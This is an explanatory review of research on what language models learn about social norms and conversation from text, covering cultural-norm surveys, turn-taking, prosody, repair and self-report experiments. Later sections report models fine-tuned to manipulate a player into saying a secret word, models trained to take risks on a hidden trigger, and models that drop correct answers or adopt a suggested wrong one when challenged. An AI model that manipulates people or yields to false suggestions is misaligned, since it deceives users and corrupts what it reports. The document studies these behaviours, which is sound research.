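The models' accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. The survey had also asked people whether someone who disapproved of an act would mainly see it as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The table gives GPT-5's results for eight of the 15 behaviors and the share of answers to this question that named vulgarity.

| Behavior | GPT-5's correlation with the pattern across societies | Concerns that named vulgarity |
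|---|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirting | 0.58 | 46% |
| Swearing | 0.42 | 46% |
| Listening to music on headphones | 0.31 | 10% |
| Shouting in anger | 0.23 | 20% |
| Arguing | 0.16 | 15% |
| Reading the newspaper | 0.11 | 8% |
| Talking | 0.07 | 13% |

Across all 15 behaviors, the four models' average accuracy correlated with the vulgarity share at 0.88. The link also held across the 150 scenarios after the researchers controlled for how much societies differed on each one. Concerns about inconsiderateness or lack of sense did not predict greater accuracy.

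Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity. Travel guides, for instance, warn visitors about kissing in public but seldom explain how people in each country feel about someone reading a newspaper at a party. If they are right, much of what models know about cultural differences comes from explicit descriptions. If models learned only from behavior shown in text, talking should have been one of the easiest behaviors for them to judge, since novels, chats and transcripts contain far more talking than kissing.

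However, a written account of someone talking may give little evidence of whether other people approve. A story in which two passengers chat on a bus rarely mentions that nobody minded. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) questioned the common assumption that people write about things roughly as often as they happen. People tend to leave out things too ordinary to mention, and most compliance with norms is ordinary. If passengers in one country tolerate phone calls and passengers in another silently resent them, the written record of both journeys may be the same.

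Adding more text of the same kind may not help. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied a similar problem in models that combine images and text. People who caption photographs seldom say how many objects there are or which one is on the left, and models trained on their captions were bad at counting and spatial relations. Larger models and larger collections of captions did not solve the problem, but training on captions from people who had been told to include such details helped. The equivalent for norms would be to ask people about them directly, as the survey did.

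The correlation of 0.88 between GPT-5's accuracy and the vulgarity share is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends heavily on kissing, flirting and swearing. Across the other 12 behaviors, the correlation is only about 0.3. Eriksson and colleagues call their interpretation provisional because they had only 15 behaviors.

Another explanation is that the models rely on general information about which societies are conservative and which are permissive. Attitudes to kissing and flirting probably follow that division closely, whereas attitudes to talking or bargaining may not. A model could then do well on kissing even if its training text included little about kissing norms in any particular country. The general information might still come from explicit descriptions, but more from descriptions of religion and politics than from descriptions of everyday manners.

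### Missing knowledge or poor prompting

The models may contain more information about cultural differences than their answers show, either because the prompts failed to elicit it or because the models were bad at turning it into numbers. Eriksson and colleagues say their analyses cannot distinguish these possibilities from the models lacking the information.

Poor use of the rating scale could explain why the estimated differences were too small, but not why their pattern was wrong, since doubling every estimated difference would leave the correlation unchanged. The models also did not understate differences in general, since within each society their ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did.

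Small estimates are in fact sensible for a forecaster who knows little. Measure societies' departures from the average in units of their standard deviation. If a model's estimates have a standard deviation of *k* in those units and a correlation of *r* with the truth, its average squared error is

1 + k² − 2kr

The error is smallest when k = r. With GPT-5's average figures of k = 0.49 and r = 0.27, the error is 0.98, barely better than the error of 1 from assuming that all societies are the same. Stretching the estimates to full size would raise the error to 1.46, while shrinking them to k = 0.27 would lower it to 0.93. GPT-5's estimated differences between societies were smaller than the real ones but still too large given how weakly the two were correlated, so the weak correlation is the main thing to explain.

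Poor prompting could explain it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give the example of GPT-4o answering "orange" when asked in Japanese what color pumpkins are, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. They also measured how a smaller model's internal states differed between prompts with and without cultural context, then used that difference to alter the model's internal state. Karvonen had used the same method to change a chess model's playing strength. The altered model's answers fit the local culture even though the prompt did not name it.

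Eriksson and colleagues named the society in every prompt they used to measure accuracy, so the models did not have to guess the culture. But Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming a country also made models' stories more stereotyped, while altering the models' internal state made the stories less so. Relying on stereotypes could produce good answers about kissing and poor ones about talking, even if the model contained more detailed knowledge. Post-training may also hide some of that knowledge, as it seems to pull forecasts of bargaining toward behavior people approve of.

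Prompting in local languages helped a little. In a test on 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in the size of the differences. But in a smaller test on four societies, the extra variation matched the survey better for only two of the four models.

A better test would use a model whose training text can be searched. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel et al., 2024) traced what one such model, OLMo-7B, wrote about the food and clothing of 110 cultures to documents in its training data. The model had learned to link more dishes and garments specifically with the cultures that appeared more often in those documents. For norms, researchers could separately count the passages that state how a society regards a behavior and those that only show people doing it and others reacting. If open discussion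 is what matters, accuracy should rise with the number of passages that state the norm, even for behaviors that nobody finds vulgar.

To check for hidden knowledge, researchers could train a simple probe to predict the survey averages from the model's internal state, then test it on societies left out of training. If the probe predicted attitudes to talking as accurately as attitudes to kissing, the knowledge was in the model and the prompts had failed to bring it out. Researchers could test more directly what models can learn from each kind of text by training one copy of a model on descriptions and another on traces from the same societies, then testing both on new scenarios.

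### Judging a norm and acting on it

Models that can estimate what people find appropriate do not reliably act on those estimates. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro everyday tasks in 550 simulated scenes. Each model saw the scene and a goal, such as reaching a place across the road, then planned a series of actions. It could reach the goal by following a norm, such as using the crosswalk, or by breaking it.

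| What the prompt said about norms | Plans that followed the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.7% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 43.9% |
| The specific rule | 63.8% |

When the prompt didn't mention norms, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They almost never avoided private rooms without being told to, but did so 71.3% of the time when the prompt stated the rule.

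The main difficulty seems to be noticing that a norm applies. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a written description of the relevant objects and people, without mentioning any norm, its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5%. This resembles Ryle's chess player, who knew the maxims but not when to apply them. However, some failures may occur because the model interprets its instructions narrowly. A model told only to use a dish might not treat washing it as part of the task.

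Acting well in an unfamiliar group also requires learning norms that no text describes. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a model in a simulated community with an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door people may leave by. The model can watch the other members, and a red cross marks anyone who breaks the rule. After 200 steps, it has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, or 90.7% when told the rule, so most of its difficulty was in working out the rule.

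The models learned most from breaking the rule themselves, less from seeing others break it, and almost nothing from seeing others follow it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that members must keep their distance from people in other groups. It then saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the idea only after it was penalized itself. The experiment tests learning from what a model observes during a task, which may work differently from learning during training. Still, ordinary compliance was hard to learn from even when the models could see every move, and written records leave most of it out.

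## Spoken conversation: what a transcript leaves out

Many everyday norms concern talk itself. People know when to reply, how long they can stay silent and how to turn down an invitation without causing offense, though few could say how they do it. Researchers have worked out many of these methods by studying recordings, so a skill can be recovered from a record of behavior even if the people who use it have never described it. A language model usually has less to learn from than those researchers had, because a transcript omits most of what the voice conveys, and much talk leaves no record.

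### Rules recovered from recordings

Conversation analysis grew out of the sociologist Harvey Sacks's work in the 1960s on recorded phone calls to a suicide-prevention center. Conversation analysts listen to the same few seconds of tape many times, write down every pause and overlap, and look for patterns, rather than asking speakers to explain themselves. They also treat each reply as evidence of how the speaker understood the previous remark. If a man asks "Are you busy tonight?" and his friend answers "Why, what's on?", the friend evidently took the question as the start of an invitation.

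In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson explained how people take turns with so few gaps and overlaps. A turn consists of units such as words, phrases and sentences, and another person may start speaking at the end of any unit. If the current speaker has picked someone, for example by asking Anna a question, Anna should speak next. Otherwise anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody does, the current speaker may continue.

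People followed the rules of turn-taking long before anyone wrote them down. Listeners have to predict when a unit of speech will end, because waiting for silence would leave a gap after every turn. Even a quick "hmm" normally comes at the end of a unit, according to *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak* (Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter, 2024).

Explicit descriptions of how to refuse can differ greatly from how people do it. In *Just Say No?* (1999), the psychologists Celia Kitzinger and Hannah Frith used conversation analysis to criticize programs that taught young women to refuse unwanted sex with a plain "no". People seldom refuse anything that way. They hesitate, say something appreciative and give a reason, and sometimes a silence or a half-hearted yes is enough. Listeners ordinarily understand all of these as refusals, so Kitzinger and Frith argued that a woman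 should not have to say "no" to be understood. A model that learned about refusal only from such programs would sound abrupt when refusing and would miss most of the refusals it received. However, the skill was not wholly tacit, since young women in their study could describe the usual ways of refusing quite well. The programs left out something that ordinary speakers could have explained.

### One refusal, written two ways

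In an invented example, Maya asks Tom to help her move a sofa on Saturday. A plain transcript gives his reply as "Yeah, I could probably do that." Conversation analysts use a notation devised by Gail Jefferson. In a simplified version, the same reply might be "(1.2) .hh Ye:ah, (0.5) I could ↓pro:bably do that." The numbers are silences in seconds, ".hh" is an audible breath in, a colon marks a stretched sound and the arrow marks a drop in pitch.

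The plain version reads as a yes with a slight reservation. The marked version sounds like a no from someone who doesn't want to say it, because a long delay before an answer often signals reluctance. Maya hears the reluctance and says, "Actually, don't worry, I'll ask my brother."

Her answer does appear in the plain transcript, so a model can learn something from it about what Tom meant. Suppose that 30% of people who give Tom's reply are reluctant, and that the person asking withdraws the request from 80% of the reluctant ones and 5% of the willing ones. Going by the words alone, the best forecast is the same every time:

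p(request withdrawn) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5%

Once Maya has withdrawn her request, the chance that Tom was reluctant rises to 0.24 / 0.275 = 87%. From many such transcripts, a model could learn that "I could probably do that" is sometimes a hidden refusal, but not when. If it imitated Maya, it would withdraw about a quarter of its requests, whether or not the other person was willing. Maya knew something that wasn't in the record, as did the bicycle buyers who had phoned the seller beforehand.

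### How much the voice adds

In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of loss. Prosody is the melody of speech, including its pitch, tempo and loudness. The measure they used, mutual information, is the amount by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a feature Y, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, and its text T, it is

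MI(Y;T) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the feature before reading the sentence, and H(Y|T) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If half of all sentences are sarcastic, H(Y) is 1 bit. The text then carries 1 bit about sarcasm if it always reveals whether a sentence is sarcastic, and 0 bits if it gives no clue.

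Replacing the text with the audio recording, A, gives MI(Y;A). The recording contains both the words and the voice, so subtracting MI(Y;T) leaves roughly what the voice adds. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, the researchers trained some models to classify sentences from text and others from sound, then measured the probability each model gave the correct label for sentences it had not seen. The sarcasm data were 690 lines from television comedies, half of them sarcastic. The emotion data, which had ten categories, and the question data came from podcasts.

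| Feature | Text alone | Added by the voice | Whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | about 0.02 bits | 0.20 bits | about 0.22 bits |
| Emotion | under 0.05 bits | 0.46 bits | about 0.5 bits |
| Whether it is a question | about 0.27 bits | 0.38 bits | about 0.65 bits |

Yadavalli and colleagues report the values for the voice, and the other values follow from the ratios they give. For sarcasm and emotion, the recording carried over ten times as much information as the text. For questions, it carried only 2.4 times as much, because English word order already marks most questions. The researchers had removed the punctuation, but "Are you coming" is still clearly a question, while "You're leaving already" could be a question or a complaint. In absolute terms, the voice added more information about questions than about sarcasm.

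In the sarcasm results, 0.02 bits is equivalent to a forecaster being right 58% of the time, with equal confidence about every sentence. On the same basis, 0.22 bits is equivalent to being right 77% of the time, so even the recordings left a great deal of doubt.

The size of the gap depends on the models and the clips. The text models were versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A newer model might infer more from the same words, although the larger versions of GPT-2 did little better than the smaller ones. Comedy actors may exaggerate a sarcastic tone, and some clips may include audience laughter.

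A larger reservation is that every model was given only one sentence. "I really love this place!" could be sincere or sarcastic on its own, but after ten lines of complaints about the hotel it is clearly sarcastic. Yadavalli and colleagues cite earlier work in which the preceding lines made sarcasm easier to detect, and they expect longer context to help with text more than with sound. Language models normally have that context, so they probably lose less by not hearing the speaker than the tenfold difference suggests.

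The measurements also concern transcribed speech, not messages composed as text. A person typing a sarcastic message knows that the reader cannot hear it, and may add italics or an emoji. Chat logs and forum threads should therefore lose less than transcripts do, but they contain the methods people use in writing, which may differ from those they use aloud.

### Knowing when to speak

Turn-taking is a good test of what a model can recover from words, because listeners seem to rely heavily on words. In a 2006 experiment that Umair and colleagues cite, people could still predict the end of a turn when researchers flattened the speaker's pitch. They did worse when the researchers kept the intonation but made the words unrecognizable. But a flattened recording still has rhythm and pauses, so it contains more than a transcript does.

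Umair and colleagues looked for the places where a listener could reply, including those where the original listener had stayed quiet. They took 55 turns, about 28 minutes of talk, from recorded conversations between students and played them to 118 people, who said "hmm" or "yes" aloud whenever they felt a response would be appropriate. About 59 people heard each turn, and a place counted if more than 30% of them responded there. The researchers then gave each turn to language models one word at a time and asked after every word whether a listener could respond.

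They scored the models on precision (the share of places a model marked that were right) and recall (the share of the right places that it found). The two combine into a single score:

F_β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

With β = 1, which weights precision and recall equally, GPT-4o scored highest, at only 0.15 out of 1, and no other model reached 0.07. One small model marked almost every word, so it found 92% of the places, but only 3.4% of its marks were correct. That suggests about one word in 30 was a correct place, in which case GPT-4o's precision of 15% was well above chance, though still poor.

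GPT-4o scored slightly lower when given an explanation of turn-taking theory (0.147) than when given the instructions the listeners had received (0.152). The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the listeners heard the recordings and the models received only the words. Individual listeners must also have disagreed with the majority fairly often, so even a person would not have scored 1.

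A newer study of the same recordings, *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (Umair and de Ruiter, 2026), found much more information in the words. The researchers lowered the threshold for labeling a position as a place to respond, so that 16% of positions qualified. They used β = 0.5, which gives more weight to precision, because they considered interrupting someone worse than answering late. Asking models directly still worked badly, and giving them the speaker's actual next words did not reliably help. Further training on labeled examples helped only a little, and the score fell again when they used all the examples.

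They then tried using a model's predictions instead of its answers. After each word, Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 25 possible continuations of the turn. A second model measured how similar these were in meaning, and a fixed rule marked each place where the similarity changed unusually sharply. When the continuations suddenly converge, a listener can probably tell where the speaker is heading, while a sudden divergence may mean the speaker has finished one thought and is free to start another.

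| Method | Score (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Marking every word | about 0.19 |
| Asking a model, best result | 0.22 |
| Further training on labeled turns, best result | 0.27 |
| Uncertainty about the next word, average | 0.32 |
| Spread of meanings in the continuations, average | 0.545 |

The first row follows from the 16% figure and shows that the direct answers were of little use. The last row averages 2,304 versions of the method, the lowest of which scored 0.385. Two continuations worked about as well as 25. As with simulated replies in bargaining and forum quarrels, the model's predictions were more informative than its direct answers.

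The improvement came partly from Umair and de Ruiter's rule, which they based on theories of how listeners anticipate the end of a turn. An explicit description of this skill therefore helped to extract what the model had learned. A simpler rule, such as marking the end of every clause, might also score well and would be a useful comparison.

Language models can predict who will speak more easily than when. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in recorded meetings, text-only models predicted the next speaker better than people did. A model that also received sound and video was better than the text-only models at judging whom a speaker was addressing and whether the turn was about to change hands, but worse than people at both. The earlier conversation often makes the next speaker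 obvious, as when a question about costs comes up and one person manages the budget.

Recordings of ordinary conversation are little help in teaching a model when to speak, because they show where people replied but not where else they could have. Umair and colleagues addressed this by asking dozens of people to respond to the same recording.

### Learning from dialogue alone

A model trained only on conversation can show what can be learned from a plain transcript. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of talk between young children and their caregivers. Each training example consisted of three consecutive turns with speaker labels. They removed notes about tone and gesture, and split utterances wherever the transcript recorded a pause.

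The test paired a caregiver's remark with the child's real reply and with a random reply of the same length, then checked which reply the dialogue model rated as more likely. It excluded real replies that repeated the caregiver's words. The dialogue model rated the real reply higher 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a model trained on a broader mix of text, about 30% of it speech to children. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison model did better on a standard grammar test, scoring 72% to the dialogue model's 56%. It still led, 77.7% to 65.5%, on a grammar test limited to words found in the children's conversations.

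Knowing which reply fits is partly separate from knowing which sentence is grammatical, and dialogue transcripts are better for teaching the first. Caregivers sometimes state a rule, such as "say thank you", but this training text contained about as little advice on conversation as the haggling dialogues Lewis and colleagues used.

The dialogue model's advantage over the comparison model may not reflect much social skill. Some replies can be matched to questions by topic, such as a reply about a cat to a question about a kitten, or by form, such as "no" to a yes-or-no question. The dialogue model was also trained on thousands of exchanges in the same format as the test, which may have helped it.

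Further training on real exchanges helped more than training on artificial ones. Padovani and colleagues taught the dialogue model to prefer real replies to random ones, and its score on new pairs rose to 68.4%. When a larger language model wrote the preferred replies, the score reached only 64.9%. The larger model's replies may have been too neat, since real children answer in fragments and change the subject. The comparison is imperfect because the two replies in each training pair matched in length, as they did in the test, only when the preferred reply was real. A useful follow-up study would train the same model on transcripts that keep their pause marks and test whether it predicts replies better.

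### Handling misunderstanding

In conversation analysis, *repair* means the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. One person signals a problem, perhaps with "Huh?" or "Which Friday?", and someone then fixes it. People generally prefer speakers to correct themselves, so a listener who notices a mistake will often ask about it instead of correcting it. The basic pattern is similar in many languages.

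Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested repair in five models from 2024 and 2025. They used 2,511 math problems with answers and 2,600 unsolvable ones, such as one involving rows of −6 crayons. A good conversational partner would point out what was wrong with an unsolvable problem. After each answer, the researchers asked "Are you sure?", asked the same about the model's specific answer, or suggested that the answer should be 36, which was never correct.

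| Model | Unsolvable problems handled properly at first | Right answers kept when challenged | Wrong answers to solvable problems corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 98% | 12–24% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 63–92% | up to 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70-billion-parameter version) | 18% | 57–69% | 62–70% |

Every model tried to solve more than half of the unsolvable problems. The instructions asked for a final answer in a box, which encouraged this, and 42% to 70% of these attempts included a mention that something was wrong. When challenged, the models that kept their right answers mostly kept their wrong ones too, while DeepSeek's model gave up many of both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely abandoned a right answer to a solvable problem, but when the researchers suggested 36 as the answer to the unsolvable ones,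 it gave that answer 1,127 times.

People can often hear whether "Are you sure?" expresses doubt or asks for reassurance. In text the question is ambiguous, so a model has to rely on context or on a general tendency to keep or change its answer. These models differed greatly in that tendency, although they had probably learned from many of the same internet conversations. Their wording also differed. A simple classifier identified which of the five had written a first answer 59% of the time, and which had written a reply to a challenge 85% of the time. Differences in post-training are a likely cause, and Lachenmaier and colleagues suspect that human feedback favoring helpful answers also explains why the models tried to solve impossible problems.

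The study does not show how people would respond to the same challenges. Math is also an unusual setting for repair because the answer is either right or wrong, whereas when one friend misunderstands another's joke, they settle what it meant as they talk. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, these models could produce fluent dialogue but could not reliably deal with trouble in it.

### Talk that nobody writes down

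A transcript loses part of a conversation, and most conversations are never transcribed. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that this untranscribed talk contains knowledge that models cannot get from written sources. Their main example comes from the physicists who search for gravitational waves, a group Collins studied for 45 years. He sent some of them a paper in which a university physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One physicist called it professionally done, but none of them intended to follow it up.

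Collins compiled eight reasons from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. The physicists had never heard of the author, the journal or any similar article by the same person. The author had achieved little, and the journal and the paper mostly cited a small circle of people. The paper resembled many others by opponents of relativity, and physicists considered that argument long over. Its style seemed wrong in ways they could not fully specify, and their training had taught them to focus elsewhere. Collins and Thorne say scientists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking with other experts in small, closed groups. Language models do not belong to those groups, so they lack the shared understanding that Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

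Most of these reasons leave evidence in print, though. A model that has learned from the literature could pick up how often physicists cite an author, which journals they use and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria this way, but they object that nobody can say how much self-citation is too much, and note that their own paper cites Collins heavily. But a model doesn't need a stated cutoff if it has learned from enough examples, just as the chess models didn't need a rule for rating a player.

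Collins and Thorne's stronger objection is that judging by what is common would rule out every radical idea. Physicists sometimes consider a strange claim, particularly from someone they respect, as they did when Joe Weber said that an older type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had thought. But they also reject papers on incomplete evidence, and one physicist admitted that this risks missing an unknown Einstein. Collins and Thorne did not test whether a model would miss more good ideas than physicists do, which is the comparison that matters.

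Citations are a poor guide to new work. A paper may have no citations because physicists read it and dismissed it, because they never saw it, or because it has only just come out. Collins and Thorne point out that scientists hardly ever cite most published work. A paper that experts ridiculed in conversation can therefore have the same citation record as one that nobody read. The difference may show over the years if the field takes up one idea and not the other, so the argument weakens as a subject ages.

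A related experiment supports that limit. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.1 about the fine-structure constant, a number in physics that has attracted many fringe theories. Two physicists scored its answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. Like one physicist, it dismissed a supposed link with the golden ratio as coincidence. When the researchers gave another copy ten fringe papers and told it to treat them as authoritative, most of its answers scored zero. That copy was following instructions, so it may still have been able to recognize a fringe paper. The unmodified version had evidently learned the mainstream view from text. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the mainstream's dominance of technical writing online.

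Models did worse when the same team asked them to write up an invented discovery, a black hole of 1,000 solar masses orbited by a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, and none noticed that the detector could not have picked up such a pair. The limit on a neutron star's mass is standard physics, so a lack of access to private talk cannot explain why so many models missed the first error. Like the models that tried to solve the impossible math problems, they completed the task without questioning its premise.

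Collins and Thorne claim more broadly that models seem to grow cleverer mainly because people keep writing down more answers. To test this, they took the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant chooses among three boxes that hide a car and two goats, and set it after an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models they tried gave the usual advice for winning the car. All ten people whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. They had excluded four other people, including two who gave no explanation. They predicted that models would improve once the new puzzle had appeared in print, but an improvement would also fit the view that models were getting better at reasoning. Only new, unpublished puzzles could separate the two explanations. The chess models that handled check well without having seen it in training show that a model can sometimes go beyond its examples.

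If physicists' private talk became available, much of the argument would depend on access to it rather than on anything special about speech. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as conversation when the people writing them know each other in person. They accept that a model placed in a group of experts might learn from their conversation as Collins did, although they think it would first need something like a general training in physics. Their main worry is that a model trained on all recorded speech would learn from cranks as well as experts, without the control that scientific groups have over whose talk counts.

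Transcribed recordings would still miss part of what members of a group convey to each other. A physicist who calls a paper "interesting" in a flat voice may be telling colleagues not to bother with it, but a transcript would contain only the compliment. Some knowledge is passed on without words. In the early days of the laser that Collins studied, people who worked from circuit diagrams often put a heavy component on the bench, and the laser failed because the wire connecting it was too long. Those who had visited a working laboratory copied its layout, with the component mounted just above the laser and connected by a short wire. They could succeed without knowing that the wire's length mattered, so they might never have mentioned it, even if everything they said had been recorded.

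Researchers could test this directly by asking models and physicists which of a set of new papers, some from the fringe, deserve attention. They could remove the author names and journals from half of the papers to see how much each side relies on them. They could then give one group of models transcripts of the physicists' meetings and another group the same amount of published physics. If only the transcripts brought the models' choices closer to the physicists', the meetings would have supplied something missing from the published work.

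## The game Make Me Say: whether a model can state a strategy it learned by example

The people who copied a working laser's layout could build one without being able to explain why it worked. A model that learns a social strategy by imitation might also be unable to describe it. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They fine-tuned (further trained) language models on examples that showed a habit but never described it, then asked the models about their habits. One habit was manipulating the other player in a word game called Make Me Say.

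### Steering someone toward a word

In Make Me Say, a manipulator tries to get another speaker, who does not know that a game is going on, to say a secret word. The manipulator wins if the other speaker says the word and cannot work out afterward which word it was, but loses by saying the word first (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*). If the word is "ring", the manipulator might ask how a friend's marriage proposal went and what was in the little box.

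OpenAI created a version of the game in which AI systems play both parts. According to *MakeMeSay*, a UK government page about this test, GPT-4o won 30% of its games and OpenAI's o1 won 40%. In a separate run of 20 games, GPT-4o won seven, said the word itself in four and aroused suspicion in three.

Betley and colleagues' training dialogues showed a manipulator playing the game but included no explanation of the game or its aim. The secret word was therefore hidden from the model, and inferring it would help the model predict the manipulator's next message.

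### What the models could report

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 2, training one version to steer people toward saying "ring" and another toward saying "spring". They then asked each version what word it wanted the user to say. It had to pick the word from a list of ten, define it, describe a situation where it would come up, or name a film with the word in its title. The table gives the share of answers that the researchers classified as showing awareness of the trained behavior. It also includes results from a simpler experiment on risk.

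| Trained behavior | Fine-tuning all layers | Fine-tuning part of one layer | Adding one fixed set of numbers to a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering toward "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Steering toward "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |
| Choosing risky options | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing at random from the ten-word list would be right 10% of the time. But Bozoukov and colleagues give no score on the Make Me Say questions for a model that wasn't fine-tuned, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning contributed to the results. One question gave away the answer by asking how the model felt now that the user had said "Ring".

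Most of the questions also told the model that it wanted the user to say a word, so it only had to supply the word. After training on conversations that keep returning to weddings and jewelry, a model might answer "ring" to almost any question about words. A useful control would be to ask it to pick any word from the same list. If it still picked "ring", its answers might reflect an association with those topics rather than a goal. None of the questions the researchers list covers how the model gets people to say the word, which is most of the skill.

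The experiment shows that a model can learn a social strategy from dialogues that only enact it. The fine-tuning data never stated the aim, so the model must have inferred the codeword from the conversations. However, the model may already have known how to steer people. GPT-4o could win some games before fine-tuning, and its original training text may have included descriptions of manipulation or even the rules of this game. The dialogues may therefore have taught the model when to use a skill it largely had.

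The dialogues were also artificial and uniform, with every manipulator trying to get the other player to say the same word. People in a real archive have different aims, such as getting a compliment or asking for directions, and a model has to work out each person's aim from far fewer examples.

### Risky and cautious choices

In the simpler experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to consistently choose either risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one, or cautious ones. The examples never labeled an option as risky (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*). When the researchers asked a model to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking" (Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*).

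Bozoukov and colleagues' perfect score on this task has a better control than their scores on the game. When they altered a model using numbers taken from training on an unrelated habit, writing insecure code, only about 10% of its answers showed awareness of risk-taking.

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma 3, a later Google model, added a vector to its internal activations that pointed in almost the same direction whatever the model read, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In a model trained to be cautious, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions". They suggest that the model already represented the general idea of caution and that fine-tuning pushed it toward that idea, which affected both its choices and its descriptions of itself.

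If so, the result is weaker evidence about skills that nobody has named. A model learns the English words for risk and manipulation before fine-tuning, but it may have no concept for the exact length of silence that makes a seller nervous.

Habits that depend on the situation may also be harder to report. Betley and colleagues trained some models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Wang and colleagues' models, trained the same way, followed the trigger almost perfectly but did worse than the untrained model when asked whether they had a trigger, though Betley and colleagues had better results. Social skill often depends on such cues. For example, a good negotiator goes quiet after some offers and not others.

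### A city known only by its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that models can state a fact that is only implied by many separate training examples. The study fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with names such as "City 50337". One statement gave City 50337's distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometers. Others gave distances and directions from other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometers away so that no single nearby city would reveal which place it was.

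Each distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known one, and enough circles cross at a single point. If *z* is the city's location and d₁ to d_n are the stated distances, which included some random error, then

p(z | d₁, …, d_n) ∝ p(z) · Π_i p(d_i | z)

The city in this example was Paris. The model never saw all the distances together, and it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Across five such cities, it gave the correct name 56% of the time, compared with at most 20% for a model that had learned the five names but not which code went with which city. The model could also combine the answer with other knowledge, for example to pick a typical food from the right country.

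Other tasks were harder. The models could write a definition of a simple function such as x + 14 after seeing only inputs and outputs, but they struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. They also did poorly, though better than chance, when the data mixed two functions without names to show which was in use. Records of social behavior are more like this mixture, because people don't label a message as a bluff or a peace offering.

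In another task, the models had to learn how often a coin landed heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated probabilities were not very accurate, but they were usually in the right direction, and they were enough to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A model might similarly learn a slight difference in how often people accept two kinds of offer, yet describe it only vaguely.

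### Skill that comes before words

A label such as "risk-seeking" is a crude description. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report finer details. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between two options that differed on five attributes. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and chose the option with the higher score:

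score = Σ_i w_i · x_i

Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 100 and ceiling height a weight of −50. A condo rated 0.6 for light and 0.8 for height scores 60 − 40 = 20, while one rated 0.4 for light and 0.2 for height scores 40 − 10 = 30. Macbeth picks the darker condo even though light matters most to him, so a single choice can mislead an observer about his priorities.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version on 50 choices per character, without stating how much weight each character gave to each attribute. They then asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing for that character. The models' reports correlated with the weights estimated from their own choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos cannot explain the result. Training the models to report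 the weights for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75.

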